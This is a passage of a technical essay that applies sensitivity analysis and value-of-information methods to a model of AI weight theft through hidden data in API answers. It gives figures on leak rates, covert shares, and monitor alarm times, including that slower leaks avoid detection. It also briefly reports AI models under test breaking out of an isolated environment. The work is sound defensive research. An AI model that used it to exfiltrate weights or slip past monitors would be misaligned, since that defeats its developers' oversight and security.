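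Becker doesn't recommend plain logarithms either, because they give too much weight to differences that nobody cares about, which for a repository are differences between tiny doses. For T, a logarithmic scale gives the step from 1,000 to 100,000 years the same weight as the step from 3 to 300 days, although only the second matters to a defender. The shares of log T are still the better summary, since the variance in days depends almost entirely on the longest and least relevant times. But neither scale shows what makes a theft dangerously quick.

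### Looking only at the dangerous region

*Shapley effects for sensitivity analysis with correlated inputs* (Iooss and Prieur, 2017) lists "factors mapping" among the purposes of a sensitivity analysis. This means finding the inputs most responsible for results in a particular region. For T, that region could be anything under the 30 days a response team might need. The next table fixes traffic at each of Brown and colleagues' four profiles and lets the other inputs vary over their example ranges.

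| Profile | Median T | Chance that T is under 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| Text | 395 years | 0% |
| Text and images | 7.7 years | 1.6% |
| Text, images and voice | 143 days | 25% |
| Text, images, voice and video | 3.7 days | 82% |

This is easier to act on than knowing that traffic causes 66 per cent of the variance. Within these ranges, a service that streams video has a large chance of a T under 30 days, while one that keeps sound and video away from the weights has little chance. In the text-and-images row, T is short only when the number of accounts and the hidden fraction are both near their upper limits. Brown and colleagues set both at those limits, so their inputs give 3.7 days for a profile whose median is 7.7 years.

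The zero in the first row is exact, but only for these ranges. With traffic at 240,000 bits a day, even the most dangerous combination of the other inputs gives a theft time of 104 days. If the limit on N were higher, the zero would no longer be guaranteed.

### Dividing the variance of the chance of success

The attacker's chance of finishing unnoticed, (1 − p)^T, also depends on the daily detection probability p. This function has no convenient logarithmic form that solves the problem, but a small grid can show the method. The grid uses three values of T from Brown and colleagues' profiles, which are 3.68 days (text and images, compressed), 187.5 days (text, compressed) and 6,000 days (text, uncompressed). Each is combined with a p of 0.1, 1 or 10 per cent, and all nine cases are treated as equally likely.

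| T | p = 0.1% | p = 1% | p = 10% | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.68 days | 99.6% | 96.4% | 67.9% | 88.0% |
| 187.5 days | 82.9% | 15.2% | Practically zero | 32.7% |
| 6,000 days | 0.2% | Practically zero | Practically zero | 0.1% |
| Average | 60.9% | 37.2% | 22.6% | 40.2% |

Written as fractions, the nine chances have a variance of 0.182. The three row averages show the effect of T alone, and their variance is 0.132, or 72 per cent of the total. The three column averages show the effect of p alone, and their variance is 0.025, or 14 per cent. The remaining 14 per cent is interaction, which arises because p makes a great difference to a six-month theft but much less to one that takes four days or 16 years. Adding the interaction to each input's own share gives total-order indices of 86 per cent for T and 28 per cent for p.

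An analyst who studied only T would therefore conclude that detection isn't worth investigating. The flood study found a similar change in ranking within a single model. Near the dam, the uncertainty in flood depth came mainly from the details of the breach, but farther downstream it came mainly from how strongly the waste resisted flowing.

The ranking also depends on which services the grid includes. If the developer keeps images off the servers that hold the weights, the 3.68-day row no longer applies. With only the two text rows, T accounts for 29 per cent of the variance, p for 36 per cent and their interaction for 35 per cent. Detection becomes the more important input because the grid no longer includes a theft that finishes before detection has much chance to work.

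### Cheaper screening for slower models

The formula for T takes almost no time to calculate, so an ordinary laptop can sample it a million times. A slower model, such as a detailed simulation of a data centre's network, might have 50 uncertain inputs and take an hour per run. According to Iooss and Prieur, estimating Sobol' indices by sampling takes several hundred or several thousand runs per input. At 1,000 runs per input, analysing the network simulation would take nearly six years on one machine.

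Morris screening is a first step that requires fewer runs. The analyst starts from a random combination of inputs, changes one input and records the effect, then changes the next, until every input has changed once. Repeating this from other starting points gives each input's average effect and shows how much that effect varies. An input with small effects everywhere can be fixed at one value. An input whose effect varies widely either interacts with others or has a non-linear effect. The analyst still changes one input at a time, but Saltelli and colleagues class the method as global because it tests effects at many points instead of around a single base case. With 50 inputs, 20 starting points would take 1,020 runs, or about six weeks.

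Morris screening ranks the inputs roughly and does not give their shares of the variance. It is unnecessary for the formula for T, because on a logarithmic scale each input has the same effect from every starting point, and the exact shares take a few minutes to work out with a calculator. It would become useful if somebody replaced the formula with a simulation of the network, the customers and the security team.

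### When the inputs depend on one another

All the indices so far assume that the inputs are independent, meaning that learning one reveals nothing about the others. At least three pairs of inputs in the model probably violate this assumption.

The first pair is the number of parameters and the bits per parameter. Brown and colleagues found signs that larger models are easier to compress, at least when they measured errors in the weights. If so, a large parameter count would tend to go with fewer bits per parameter, and the two would partly offset each other in the payload size. The effect on T is small because both ranges are fairly narrow. A correlation of −0.5 between their logarithms would reduce the variance of log T by only 4 per cent with all media profiles, or 8 per cent for text alone.

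Dependence between the attacker's activity and p matters much more. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues found that faster leaks are generally easier to detect, so a faster theft would tend to have a higher p. In the extreme case, only three of the nine cells in the grid could occur: 3.68 days with a p of 10 per cent, 187.5 days with 1 per cent, and 6,000 days with 0.1 per cent. The chances of success would be 68, 15 and 0.2 per cent, and their variance would be less than half that of the full grid. The near-certain success in the top left corner would disappear, because it requires a fast theft with a low p.

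Sobol' indices do not make sense in this example because T and p each determine the other. Each input therefore has a first-order index of 100 per cent, and the two shares add up to 200 per cent. Each has a total-order index of zero, because neither can vary once the other is fixed. By the usual rule for total-order indices, an analyst would wrongly conclude that neither input matters.

The third pair is the hidden fraction, s, and the type of media. If images, sound and video can hide more than text, as Brown and colleagues suggest, a service with high traffic will also tend to have a high s. High traffic and high s both shorten T, so this correlation widens the spread of T.

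Iooss and Prieur derived formulas for a sum of correlated inputs with bell-shaped distributions. These formulas can serve as a guide for log T. The next table shows their results for all media profiles, with an illustrative correlation of 0.5 between the logarithms of traffic and the hidden fraction. The variances of the individual inputs are unchanged.

| Input | Independent | First-order | Total-order | Shapley effect |
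|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic per user | 66% | 76% | 38% | 57% |
| Hidden fraction | 12.5% | 45% | 7% | 26% |
| Accounts | 12.5% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Bits per parameter | 7% | 6% | 6% | 6% |
| Parameters | 2% | 1% | 1% | 1% |

The first-order index of the hidden fraction rises from 12.5 to 45 per cent, because someone who learned its value would also learn something about the traffic. Its total-order index falls to 7 per cent, because someone who already knew the traffic would learn less from the hidden fraction. Both figures are correct, but they measure different things, and neither is a share of a whole, since the first-order indices add up to 138 per cent and the total-order indices to 62 per cent.

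The Shapley effects in the last column do add up to 100 per cent, apart from rounding. They are based on the Shapley value from cooperative game theory, which divides a joint profit fairly among partners. To apply it to a model, the analyst adds the inputs one at a time, records how much more of the variance each one explains, and averages the results over every possible order. Owen (2016) argues for this method in *On Shapley value for measuring importance of dependent inputs*, partly because it never gives an input a negative importance, as some other ways of handling dependence can. In the three-cell example, T and p would get 50 per cent each.

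Shapley effects combine what an input does alone with what it does through interactions and correlations, so Iooss and Prieur warn that they don't identify exactly which input to measure first. They can also assign a share of the variance to an input that isn't in the formula. For example, if p had a correlation of 0.5 with the logarithm of N, it would receive 1.6 per cent of the variance of log T, even though changing p alone doesn't change T.

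The number of runs is manageable, because the method in *A simple algorithm for global sensitivity analysis with Shapley effects* (2020) needs only one more run per sample than there are inputs, or six runs per sample for T. Knowing how the inputs depend on each other is harder. The analyst has to draw some inputs from their distribution given the values of the others, but nobody has measured how the hidden fraction varies with the type of media or how p varies with the number of accounts. The correlation of 0.5 in the table is an assumption, so a Shapley effect calculated from it is no more reliable than that assumption.

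Shapley effects are worth calculating when data show how the inputs vary together and the analyst needs a single set of shares. For T, it is usually simpler to analyze each media profile separately, with its own range for the hidden fraction. This removes most of the dependence between s and traffic without guessing a correlation. It can't remove the dependence between p and the attacker's activity, because the attacker chooses how fast to work.

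## Testing whether the model has the right form

Sensitivity analysis divides the uncertainty in a result among the inputs of an equation, but it can't show that the equation is wrong. An input that the equation leaves out has an index of zero, however much it matters in reality. For example, the time a security team needs to cut a connection appears neither in the formula for T nor in (1 − p)^T, so sampling can't reveal its importance. Sampling also can't reveal that the inputs are combined incorrectly. Brown and colleagues use a fixed p, so their equation gives a faster theft a better chance of success in every random draw.

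An analyst can test whether the model has the right form only by changing the equation and checking whether the conclusion still holds. Real thefts could differ from the published model in at least four ways. Detection may depend on speed, the thief may not bother to hide, the weights may lose value during the theft, and there may be a quicker way to get them.

### Detection that depends on speed

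Let r be the number of stolen bits that leave each day. Suppose that defenders detect the theft at a daily rate of a × r^k, where a sets how strong detection is overall and k sets how steeply it rises with speed. The theft lasts B/r days, so the expected number of detections before it finishes is

a × r^k × B/r = a × B × r^(k−1)

If detections occur independently of one another, the chance of having none is

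success = exp(−a × B × r^(k−1))

When k is 0, speed doesn't affect detection, and the formula reduces to (1 − p)^T. When k is 1, r drops out of the formula, because a theft that runs twice as fast is twice as likely to be noticed on any given day but lasts half as long. The number of users, the traffic mix, the attacker's accounts and the hidden fraction then affect how long the theft takes but not whether it succeeds, which depends only on the payload and the chance of detection per bit. When k is above 1, a slower theft is safer for the thief.

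To compare values of k, an analyst has to fix the chance of detection at one speed. The next table assumes a 0.1 per cent daily chance of detection at 0.6 gigabytes a day, the rate of data theft in Brown and colleagues' text profile. It also assumes that the payload is 112.5 gigabytes, their compressed figure, and that the attacker works at full capacity.

| k | Text (187.5 days) | Text and images (3.7 days) | Text, images and voice (4.5 hours) |
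|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 83% | 99.6% | 99.98% |
| 0.5 | 83% | 97% | 99.4% |
| 1 | 83% | 83% | 83% |
| 1.7 | 83% | 5% | Practically zero |

The equation matters more here than the value of p. If k is 0, raising p across the whole plausible range for a skilled attacker, from 0.1 to 5 per cent a day, lowers success in the text-and-images profile from 99.6 to 83 per cent. Raising k to 1.7 lowers success to 5 per cent.

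Setting k to 1 also supports the published claim about compression better than the original equation does. The uncompressed model then has a 0.2 per cent chance of getting out in every profile, and the compressed model has an 83 per cent chance. With text and images, compression would both cut the time from months to days and turn a likely failure into a likely success. With a fixed p, no profile shows both effects.

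These figures depend on the leak rate at which the daily chance of detection is 0.1 per cent. If that rate were 30.6 gigabytes a day, the full capacity of the text-and-images profile, the chance of success in that profile would be 99.6 per cent for every k in the table. Brown and colleagues don't specify a leak rate for their p. Anyone who assumes that detection depends on the leak rate needs to state both the daily chance of detection and the rate it applies to.

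### What two alarm times can show about k

Statistical theory suggests that k could lie between 1 and 2. If each stolen bit had its own small chance of revealing the theft, k would be 1. If a defender had to detect a small shift in a noisy average, halving the shift would require four times as many observations, so k would be 2.

The replay tests by Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues allow a rough measurement. For Qwen3-32B and an attacker who knew the seed, the monitor raised the alarm after a median of 85 answers at 0.0258 bits per token, and after 30 answers at 0.0474. The leak was 1.84 times faster and the alarm came 2.83 times sooner, so

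k = ln(2.83) / ln(1.84) ≈ 1.7

The answers averaged about 450 tokens, so the slower leak released roughly 985 bits before the median alarm and the faster one about 640. If k were 1, the two amounts would be equal.

This is weak evidence, because a power law with two free constants passes exactly through any two points, so two points can't test whether detection follows a power law. Using the times by which 10 or 90 per cent of the streams had set off the alarm, instead of the medians, gives a k of 1.6 or 1.8. At a third rate, 0.0103 bits per token, only 5.6 per cent of the streams set off the alarm within 250 answers, which shows only that k was at least about 1.4 over that range. The two mixture-of-experts models set off too few alarms to estimate k for them.

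Extrapolating a power law from the two points gives absurd results. To have an even chance of getting a 563-gigabyte payload past this monitor, a thief would have to leak less than 10⁻¹⁵ bits per token, at which rate the theft would never finish. But mismatches within the normal range give the monitor no evidence, so there is probably a leak rate below which the chance of detection drops to almost nothing, a threshold that a power law lacks.

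The alarm times also don't fit a constant chance of detection. If the chance were constant, a median of 85 answers would put the middle 80 per cent of alarms between about 13 and 282 answers, but the measured range was 67 to 116. The monitor accumulates evidence, so an alarm is very unlikely at first and then becomes almost certain within a short span. For this kind of defence, estimating how much data can leave before the alarm would be more accurate than assigning each day the same chance of detection, p.

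The measured k of 1.7 also applies only to an attacker who speeds up by putting more stolen bits in each token. According to Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues, this forces the attacker into choices that are harder to explain as rounding error. The attacker could instead add accounts, which leaves each answer unchanged. If the monitor followed the attacker's answers as a separate stream, as in the experiment, it would need the same number of answers to raise the alarm but would receive them sooner. The same amount would leak before the alarm, so k for accounts would be 1. If a monitor on a real service pooled all customers' answers, honest answers would dilute the attacker's. Extra accounts would then increase the attacker's share of the pool and strengthen the signal, so k for accounts could also exceed 1.

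### Sudden theft against response time

A thief who doesn't mind being noticed can use the whole upload limit at once. The attack succeeds if

B / upload limit < response time

where the response time runs from the first stolen bit until someone cuts the connection. The daily detection probability plays no part, because the defender may notice immediately and still act too late. Nor do the number of fake accounts or the hidden fraction, provided that the thief controls the connection itself.

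With the central payload of 563 gigabytes and a limit of 1 terabyte a day, the theft takes 13.5 hours. A team that cuts the connection within 12 hours stops it, but one that takes a day is too late. Uncertainty about compression could change the outcome for either team, since the low payload of 188 gigabytes would take 4.5 hours, too fast for both, and the high payload of 1,500 gigabytes would take 36 hours, slow enough for both to stop it. If response times vary, the theft's chance of success is the chance that the response takes longer than the transfer time, which is B divided by the limit.

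The comments on *Text Compression Can Help Secure Model Weights* include an argument about this equation. The reader who doubted that a day-long outage could go unnoticed argued that the important quantities were the spare capacity under the limit and how long an obvious attack could continue before someone stopped it. Rinberg replied that a limit is meant to make a theft last long enough for monitoring and incident response to work, when it would otherwise be over before anyone could act. Rinberg added that a limit is easy to verify because it should take fewer than 200 lines of code, or may just be the width of a wire.

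The two positions are compatible because the reader asked when defenders would notice, while Rinberg calculated how much an attacker could take before they acted. An outage attracts attention within minutes, but staff may spend hours treating it as a technical fault, and during that time only the limit slows the theft.

The reader's point about spare capacity means that a slower theft can succeed where a faster one fails. Suppose ordinary traffic uses half of the 1-terabyte limit. A thief who took only the unused half would need 27 hours instead of 13.5, but no customer would lose service. If staff would respond to an outage within six hours but take two days to respond to the quieter theft, the quieter thief would have time to finish. Response time therefore depends on the kind of attack, and an estimate based only on how quickly staff react to outages will be too optimistic.

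Rinberg suggested handling busy periods by permitting short bursts but enforcing a hard cap over a longer period, such as a day. This limits the daily total, but it weakens protection against a sudden theft if the payload is smaller than the cap. With a cap of 1 terabyte a day and no limit on bursts, 563 gigabytes could leave as fast as the cable allows. The limit in the formula should be the most data that can leave within the response time, which may be far more than an hour's share of the daily cap.

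### A deadline for the thief

The weights also lose value as newer models appear. The simplest way to include this is a fixed deadline, after which a stolen copy is worth nothing. Rinberg gave two years as an example. At the text profile's rate of 0.6 gigabytes a day, an attacker could take 438 gigabytes in that time. The low payload of 188 gigabytes would take 313 days, but the central payload would take 938 days and miss the deadline. Small changes in the inputs can determine whether the theft meets the deadline when T is close to it, but have no effect when T is far from it, so an elasticity calculated at the base case is of little use.

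In *Using an LLM perplexity filter to detect weight exfiltration*, Karvonen (2024) gave an early version of the deadline argument. Karvonen proposed screening outgoing text with a small language model and flagging anything that looked unlike normal language. If the outgoing data were within a few orders of magnitude of the model's size, Karvonen argued, a few such measures might make it almost impossible to steal the weights before the developer retired the model. In Karvonen's example, 1 gigabyte a day escapes the filter, so stealing GPT-4's weights, assumed to be 2 terabytes, would take 2,000 days. Karvonen notes that compression could shorten this. At Brown and colleagues' 112.5 gigabytes, the theft would take 112.5 days, well within most models' useful lives. The filter is also a weak barrier on its own because, as Rinberg and colleagues point out, an adaptive attacker can keep the text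 looking natural.

A gradual decline in value is more realistic than a sudden cut-off. If a copy loses half its value every six months, it loses about 0.38 per cent a day, nearly four times Brown and colleagues' p. This loss reduces the thief's expected gain exactly as an additional daily chance of detection would. The thief has an 83 per cent chance of finishing the 187.5-day theft, but the copy is then worth 49 per cent of its original value, so the expected gain is 41 per cent of the original value. For the 3.7-day theft, it is 98 per cent. The six months is an illustration, and the right figure depends on what the thief wants the copy for.

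A deadline matters most when k is above 1. A thief would then go as slowly as possible, and the slowest useful speed is the payload divided by the model's useful life, L. Putting r = B/L into the earlier formula gives

success = exp(−a × B^k / L^(k−1))

The table uses a k of 1.7 and the same detection strength as before, for a text-and-images service.

| Payload | Useful life | Chance of success |
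|---|---|---|
| 188 GB | 1 year | 75% |
| 563 GB | 6 months | 5% |
| 563 GB | 1 year | 16% |
| 563 GB | 2 years | 33% |
| 1,500 GB | 1 year | Under 0.01% |

With the fixed p, the 563-gigabyte theft would take 18 days at full speed and succeed 98 per cent of the time. Here, its chance of success is at most 16 per cent if the model stays useful for a year. Once the attacker can send 1.5 gigabytes a day, the traffic mix and the number of accounts no longer matter, and this service has about 20 times that capacity. Both factors would still matter on a text-only service, where the full capacity of 0.6 gigabytes a day is too low to meet the deadline.

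A provider could also try to impose a shorter deadline. Brown and colleagues tested a defence that regularly changes the weights without changing the model's answers, so that pieces stolen in different periods don't fit together. If it worked, the thief would have to finish within one period, however long the model stayed useful. But they found that an attacker could undo much of the change. Making use of a single recovered layer took only tens of training steps, although recovering the whole model this way was much harder. The period between changes therefore isn't a reliable value of L.

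### Partial copies

Brown and colleagues assume that an unfinished theft fails, which favours the defender most when the theft is long. In the uncompressed text profile, the thief has a 0.2 per cent chance of finishing the 6,000-day theft, but on average gets 17 per cent of the file out before being noticed or finishing. For the compressed model, the chance of finishing is 83 per cent and the average share taken is 91 per cent. If loss is proportional to the share taken, judging the 6,000-day theft by its chance of success greatly understates the expected loss.

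The loss may not be proportional to the fraction of the file stolen, though. If layers are missing, even a large fraction could be nearly useless. A complete but coarser copy can be worth a great deal, as Brown and colleagues' scores show. For their smaller model, the copy at 0.58 bits per parameter was 29 per cent the size of the copy at 2.03, but it kept 74 per cent of the original's lead over guessing, compared with 97 per cent for the larger copy. In the worst case for a defender, the first 29 per cent of the larger copy would be as useful as the whole of the smaller one, and stopping the theft at that point would prevent only about a quarter of the loss.

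An analyst can bound the loss by calculating it twice, once assuming that an incomplete copy is worthless and once assuming this steep early gain. If the decision is the same in both cases, the exact value of a partial copy doesn't matter.

Some parts of a system have their full value even if an attacker takes nothing else, such as a private adapter or the private prompts that Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues list among the things a compromised server could leak. These losses need separate estimates.

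### Competing routes

A thief who wants the weights, or just what they can do, will take the easiest route available. The time that matters is therefore

time to loss = shortest of (network, insider, physical removal, development machines, other routes)

If any other route is quicker, the elasticity with respect to every network input is zero. Physical removal can be much quicker: copying 3.6 terabytes to a portable drive at 500 megabytes a second, an ordinary speed for such a drive, takes two hours, while the uncompressed text theft takes 6,000 days. Brown and colleagues exclude this case from their scenario, and Karvonen assumes perfect physical security at the data centre in the deadline argument.

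RAND's 38 attack vectors fall into nine categories. Fierce Network's *Model weights are the heart of AI’s intelligence* lists several of them, including running unauthorised code, compromising credentials, gaining physical access, tampering with the supply chain and exploiting human weaknesses, for instance through bribes. Rinberg and colleagues also mention development environments and stolen backups. The count doesn't show how likely each route is, and one easy route is worse than 20 hard ones. RAND's estimates of how feasible each vector was for different kinds of attacker are more useful here.

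Several recent incidents involved routes that the network formula ignores, although none was a known theft of a leading model's weights:

- Linwei Ding, a former Google software engineer, was convicted in 2026 of stealing AI trade secrets. In August, a judge threw out part of the conviction, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). The judge acquitted Ding of espionage but upheld the conviction for theft, while calling the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble" (Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*).
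- Prosecutors have charged a former OpenAI engineer with hiding a recording device in an executive conference room to capture confidential talk about the company's technology, as Law360's *Ex-OpenAI Engineer Charged With Bugging Conference Room* reports. The allegation has not been proved.
- A small group reportedly gained access to Anthropic's Mythos model on the day of its announcement in April, partly because one member worked for an Anthropic contractor, according to Fortune (2026). They used the model without taking its weights.
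- In July, OpenAI models under test broke out of an isolated environment, moved through the company's research systems and reached a database at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. SiliconANGLE describes the route, and Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #78*, date Hugging Face's announcement to 16 July.

The July incident bears most directly on estimates of T. It shows that research systems can have a path to the outside world that bypasses the servers answering customers. If such systems hold copies of the weights, limiting customer traffic doesn't protect those copies. The incident doesn't show that a file of several terabytes could have left the same way.

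A rival may not need the weights. In September, American security agencies warned that six China-based firms had extracted capabilities from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok through large-scale distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers (eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026)). Brown and colleagues note that distilled models typically perform much worse than the original, so distillation is an alternative to theft only for a rival that can accept an inferior copy. Research know-how is another substitute for the weights. RAND's 2026 report on the subject identifies 44 attack vectors and concludes that know-how is harder to protect than weights because it is spread across people, documents and code.

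Other routes to the weights limit the value of a longer T. Suppose the chance of losing the weights within a year is 2 per cent through the network and 10 per cent through all other routes. If the two risks are independent, the total is 11.8 per cent. Halving the network risk lowers the total to 10.9 per cent, and removing it lowers the total to 10 per cent. The real benefit could be smaller, because a thief who finds one route closed may try another.

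Network limits are still useful against a remote attacker with no insider and no way into the building. That attacker can't use the two-hour route, so T may be the only figure that matters, and the comparison has to be made separately for each kind of attacker. Physical seizure of a data centre is the hardest case. Rinberg speculated that upload limits, combined with enclosures that destroy the hardware when opened, might give a government time to retake the site, but added that this was probably wrong in some way, since a state might defeat the enclosures.

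### Which inputs matter under each form

The payload matters in every row of the table except the last, though it matters less when partial copies are valuable. Once the traffic is known, most of the uncertainty in T comes from the accounts and the hidden fraction, but these lose their influence in several rows.

| Form of the model | Inputs that affect the outcome | Inputs with little or no effect |
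|---|---|---|
| Fixed daily chance of detection | Payload, traffic, accounts, hidden fraction, p | Response time, useful life |
| Detection proportional to speed (k = 1) | Payload, chance of detection per bit | Traffic, accounts, hidden fraction |
| Detection rising faster than speed (k > 1) | Payload, strength of detection, k, useful life | Traffic, accounts and hidden fraction, if capacity is enough to meet the deadline |
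| Sudden theft | Payload, upload limit including bursts, response time | Accounts, hidden fraction, p |
| Fixed deadline | Useful life and every input to T, when T is close to the deadline | Small changes in any input, when T is far from it |
| Valuable partial copies | Leak rate, time until detection, value of the first bits, payload | Whether the last bits leave |
| Another route is quicker | Staff access, physical security, development machines, backups | Every network input |

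## Choosing what to measure and what to limit

A defender has to choose an upload limit before anyone knows which form of the model is right. The rankings are easier to act on if the defender first sorts the inputs into those it can set, those it can measure and those it can only put bounds on.

| Input | What the defender can do | How |
|---|---|---|
| Upload limit, including bursts | Set it | Enforce a cap outside the servers that hold the weights |
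| Traffic mix | Set it | Keep images, sound and video off those servers |
| Answer checking | Set it | Choose how many answers to check, and whether to do it before they leave |
| Outgoing traffic | Measure it | Count bytes at the network boundary |
| Attacker-controlled accounts | Measure them | Investigate accounts picked at random |
| Time to alarm and response | Measure it | Stage leaks in exercises |
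| The thief's compression | Put bounds on it | Compress copies of the developer's own model |
| The thief's patience | Put bounds on it | Plan for both a hurried thief and one who would wait for years |

Setting an input removes its uncertainty but usually has drawbacks. For example, a developer that keeps media off the servers that hold the weights has already removed most of the uncertainty about traffic.

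How well answer checking protects the weights depends on when the check happens. A provider that checks a sample of answers after sending them may catch an attacker, but it can't stop one who doesn't mind being caught. Rinberg and colleagues also suggest holding answers until they pass, and having the model rewrite any that fail. This would enforce the ceiling on hidden data. At the speeds they give for short texts, checking every answer would take a fifth to a third as much computing as writing it, and users would wait longer. About 3 per cent of harmless answers would fail, but rewriting those is much easier than investigating them.

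If a developer compresses its model to half a bit per parameter and the copy still works, a thief needs to steal no more than that. But a failed test doesn't show that a thief would need more, because someone with a better compression method might still succeed.

A ranking of inputs to T also leaves out measures that work after a theft, including the defence that Brown and colleagues find most promising. This is a watermark, a hidden 128-bit mark in the weights that records when and where that copy was in use. Adding it took a tenth of a second on one graphics processor, and they could still read it without error after training the model on another 1.2 million tokens. They didn't test deliberate attempts to remove it, and compressing the weights to half a bit each might also damage it. A watermark doesn't change T, but it could help a developer prove a theft and find the site that leaked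 the weights.

### A 30-day requirement

Suppose a developer wants the theft of a 1-trillion-parameter model to take at least 30 days. At half a bit per parameter, the payload is 62.5 gigabytes, so no more than about 2 gigabytes of stolen data can leave each day. Dividing this daily limit by the covert share gives the total daily traffic the developer can allow. The last column of the table shows T if the service sends 1 terabyte a day.

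| Covert share | What it assumes | Traffic allowed per day | T at 1 TB a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | The attacker can use every bit | 2 GB | 1.5 hours |
| 0.5% | Answer checking works, and the attacker can read every answer | 417 GB | 12.5 days |
| 0.02% | Brown and colleagues' limits on accounts and hidden fraction | 10 TB | 313 days |

With 1 terabyte of real traffic, the developer can't operate under a limit of either 2 or 417 gigabytes. It can meet the 30-day requirement only if the covert share is below the break-even value of 0.21 per cent.

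The next table shows how little compression matters to this decision. It gives T at 1 terabyte a day for copies of different quality.

| Covert share | 0.5 bits per parameter | 1.5 bits | 4 bits | 16 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.5 hours | 4.5 hours | 12 hours | 2 days |
| 0.5% | 12.5 days | 37.5 days | 100 days | 400 days |
| 0.02% | 313 days | 938 days | 2,500 days | 10,000 days |

The time needed to steal the weights depends heavily on the covert share, which is the fraction of outgoing bits the attacker can use. If the attacker can use every bit, even an uncompressed copy takes only two days to steal. If the share is 0.02 per cent, the attacker would have to compress the weights below 0.05 bits per parameter to finish within 30 days. Compression decides the outcome only when the share is 0.5 per cent, where the attacker would have to reach about 1.2 bits per parameter to meet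 the same deadline. A developer with money for one study should therefore spend it on measuring the covert share.

That study may need only a small sample of accounts. These estimates assume that each token travels as a two-byte number. Without answer checking, the hidden fraction is about 0.23, so the covert share stays below 0.21 per cent if the attacker receives less than 0.9 per cent of all traffic. The developer could be 95 per cent confident of that after sampling about 330 accounts in proportion to their traffic and finding them all clean. With answer checking, the hidden fraction is at most 0.005, so the attacker could receive up to 42 per cent of the traffic before the covert share reached the same limit, and six clean accounts would be enough.

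Six accounts are too few if investigators often fail to recognise an attacker. If they recognised only one in ten, they would need about 70 accounts with answer checking and 3,300 without it. The sampling also assumes that the attacker can't read answers sent to other customers.

### Why the gains from compression and checking don't multiply

Lossless text compression cuts traffic about 11-fold, and answer checking slows theft 200-fold. Multiplying these figures to claim a 2,200-fold gain would be a mistake, because compression lowers the cap on all bits, while checking limits the hidden bits within the traffic that the cap allows.

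A service that sends one terabyte a day at two bytes per token sends 500 billion tokens. If the check lets an attacker hide up to 0.08 bits in each token, the attacker can steal up to 5 gigabytes a day. Compressing the answers reduces the traffic to 90 gigabytes a day, but T is still 12.5 days because the service sends the same number of tokens and the attacker has the same choices among acceptable ones. The stolen data's share of the traffic rises from 0.5 to 5.6 per cent.

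The service still fails the 30-day requirement, because its 90 gigabytes of compressed tokens exceed the 37.5-gigabyte limit for compressed tokens. An analyst who used the 417-gigabyte limit in the earlier table, which was for uncompressed tokens, would wrongly conclude that the service passes. Applying the old 0.5 per cent to the new 90 gigabytes would lead to the same mistake, because it gives a T of 139 days.

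The thief has to get past both restrictions, so the tighter one sets the pace:

T = payload / (the smaller of the upload limit and the data that answers can hide per day)

Compression is still useful as a second line of defence. If an attacker got around the check completely, stealing the payload would take 17 hours under a 90-gigabyte limit, compared with 1.5 hours under a 1-terabyte limit.

Compression would increase T further only if it brought the limit below 5 gigabytes a day, which would take something as drastic as sending ten yes-or-no answers. In their compression paper, Rinberg and colleagues sketch a layered design in which the strongest model sends only such answers to a weaker model, which writes the text for the user and has its own, looser limit. They add that this may gain nothing if the weaker model is also dangerous enough to need a severe limit.

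### What a measurement is worth

In *Information Value Theory*, published in 1966, Ronald Howard imagined a clairvoyant who could reveal the true value of an unknown quantity. The most a decision-maker should pay for that knowledge is the amount by which it is expected to improve the decision:

value of knowing X = expected result of choosing after learning X − expected result of choosing now

Felli and Hazen (1998), in *Sensitivity Analysis and the Expected Value of Perfect Information*, proposed using the expected value of perfect information to measure sensitivity. They objected that other measures of decision sensitivity consider only how likely a decision is to change, not how much would be gained by changing it.

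An input can account for most of the variance in a result and still have no value by this measure. Straub, Betz and colleagues (2025), in *Sensitivity measures for engineering and environmental decision support*, give the example of Switzerland's choice among three underground sites for nuclear waste. One criterion was the chance that erosion would expose the waste within a million years. A factor may strongly affect that chance without changing which site is best, so a factor with a smaller effect may deserve more study if it is more likely to change the choice.

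*A guide to value of information methods for prioritising research* (Jackson, Johnson and colleagues, 2021) separates estimation problems from decision problems. If the aim is only to estimate a number, the value of learning an input is the expected fall in the number's variance, which is what a first-order index measures. If the aim is to choose between actions, the value is measured in money or whatever else the decision-maker cares about, which variance shares don't capture.

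In an example with invented figures, a developer thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that its covert share is above the break-even value. If it is, and the developer does nothing, the expected loss from theft is $50 million. Redesigning the service would cost $10 million and prevent that loss.

Doing nothing has an expected cost of $15 million and redesigning costs $10 million, so without more evidence the developer should redesign. If it could learn the covert share first, it would redesign only in the 30 per cent of cases where that was necessary, at an average cost of $3 million. Knowing the covert share exactly is therefore worth $7 million.

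No real study gives perfect knowledge. Suppose an exercise with staged leaks gives the right answer about whether the share is too high 80 per cent of the time. It would indicate a high share in 38 per cent of cases, so the expected cost of redesigning would be $3.8 million. In another 6 per cent, it would miss a share that was too high, which adds $3 million. The total is $6.8 million, which is $3.2 million less than the expected cost without the exercise. Jackson and colleagues call this saving the expected value of sample information, and a study is worth doing if it costs less than that.

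If the redesign cost $60 million instead, the developer wouldn't go ahead even if it knew the share was too high. Measuring the share wouldn't help with this decision then, no matter how much of the variance in T the share explained.

Straub and colleagues point out that the values of different measurements don't add up. In the 30-day decision, knowing how far a thief can compress the model is worthless if the covert share is known to be 100 or 0.02 per cent, but it could change the decision if the share is 0.5 per cent. The developer should therefore measure the covert share first, then decide whether to test compression. Straub and colleagues also recommend leaving out randomness that nobody can reduce, such as whether a random check happens to pick a malicious answer.

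The method's weakness is that it needs probabilities and a price for the loss. The 30 per cent in the example is a guess, and most developers' figures for the covert share would be guesses too.

### Plans that hold under many assumptions

Robust decision making, a method developed largely at RAND, doesn't require agreement on probabilities. *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* (Lempert, Popper and colleagues, 2013) recommends it for planning when the future is deeply uncertain. Analysts start with the plans under consideration, run each one through many plausible futures, and look for the conditions in which it fails. *Supporting Climate-Related Decisions Under Uncertainty* (Lempert, 2025) says the aim is to improve decisions rather than predictions.

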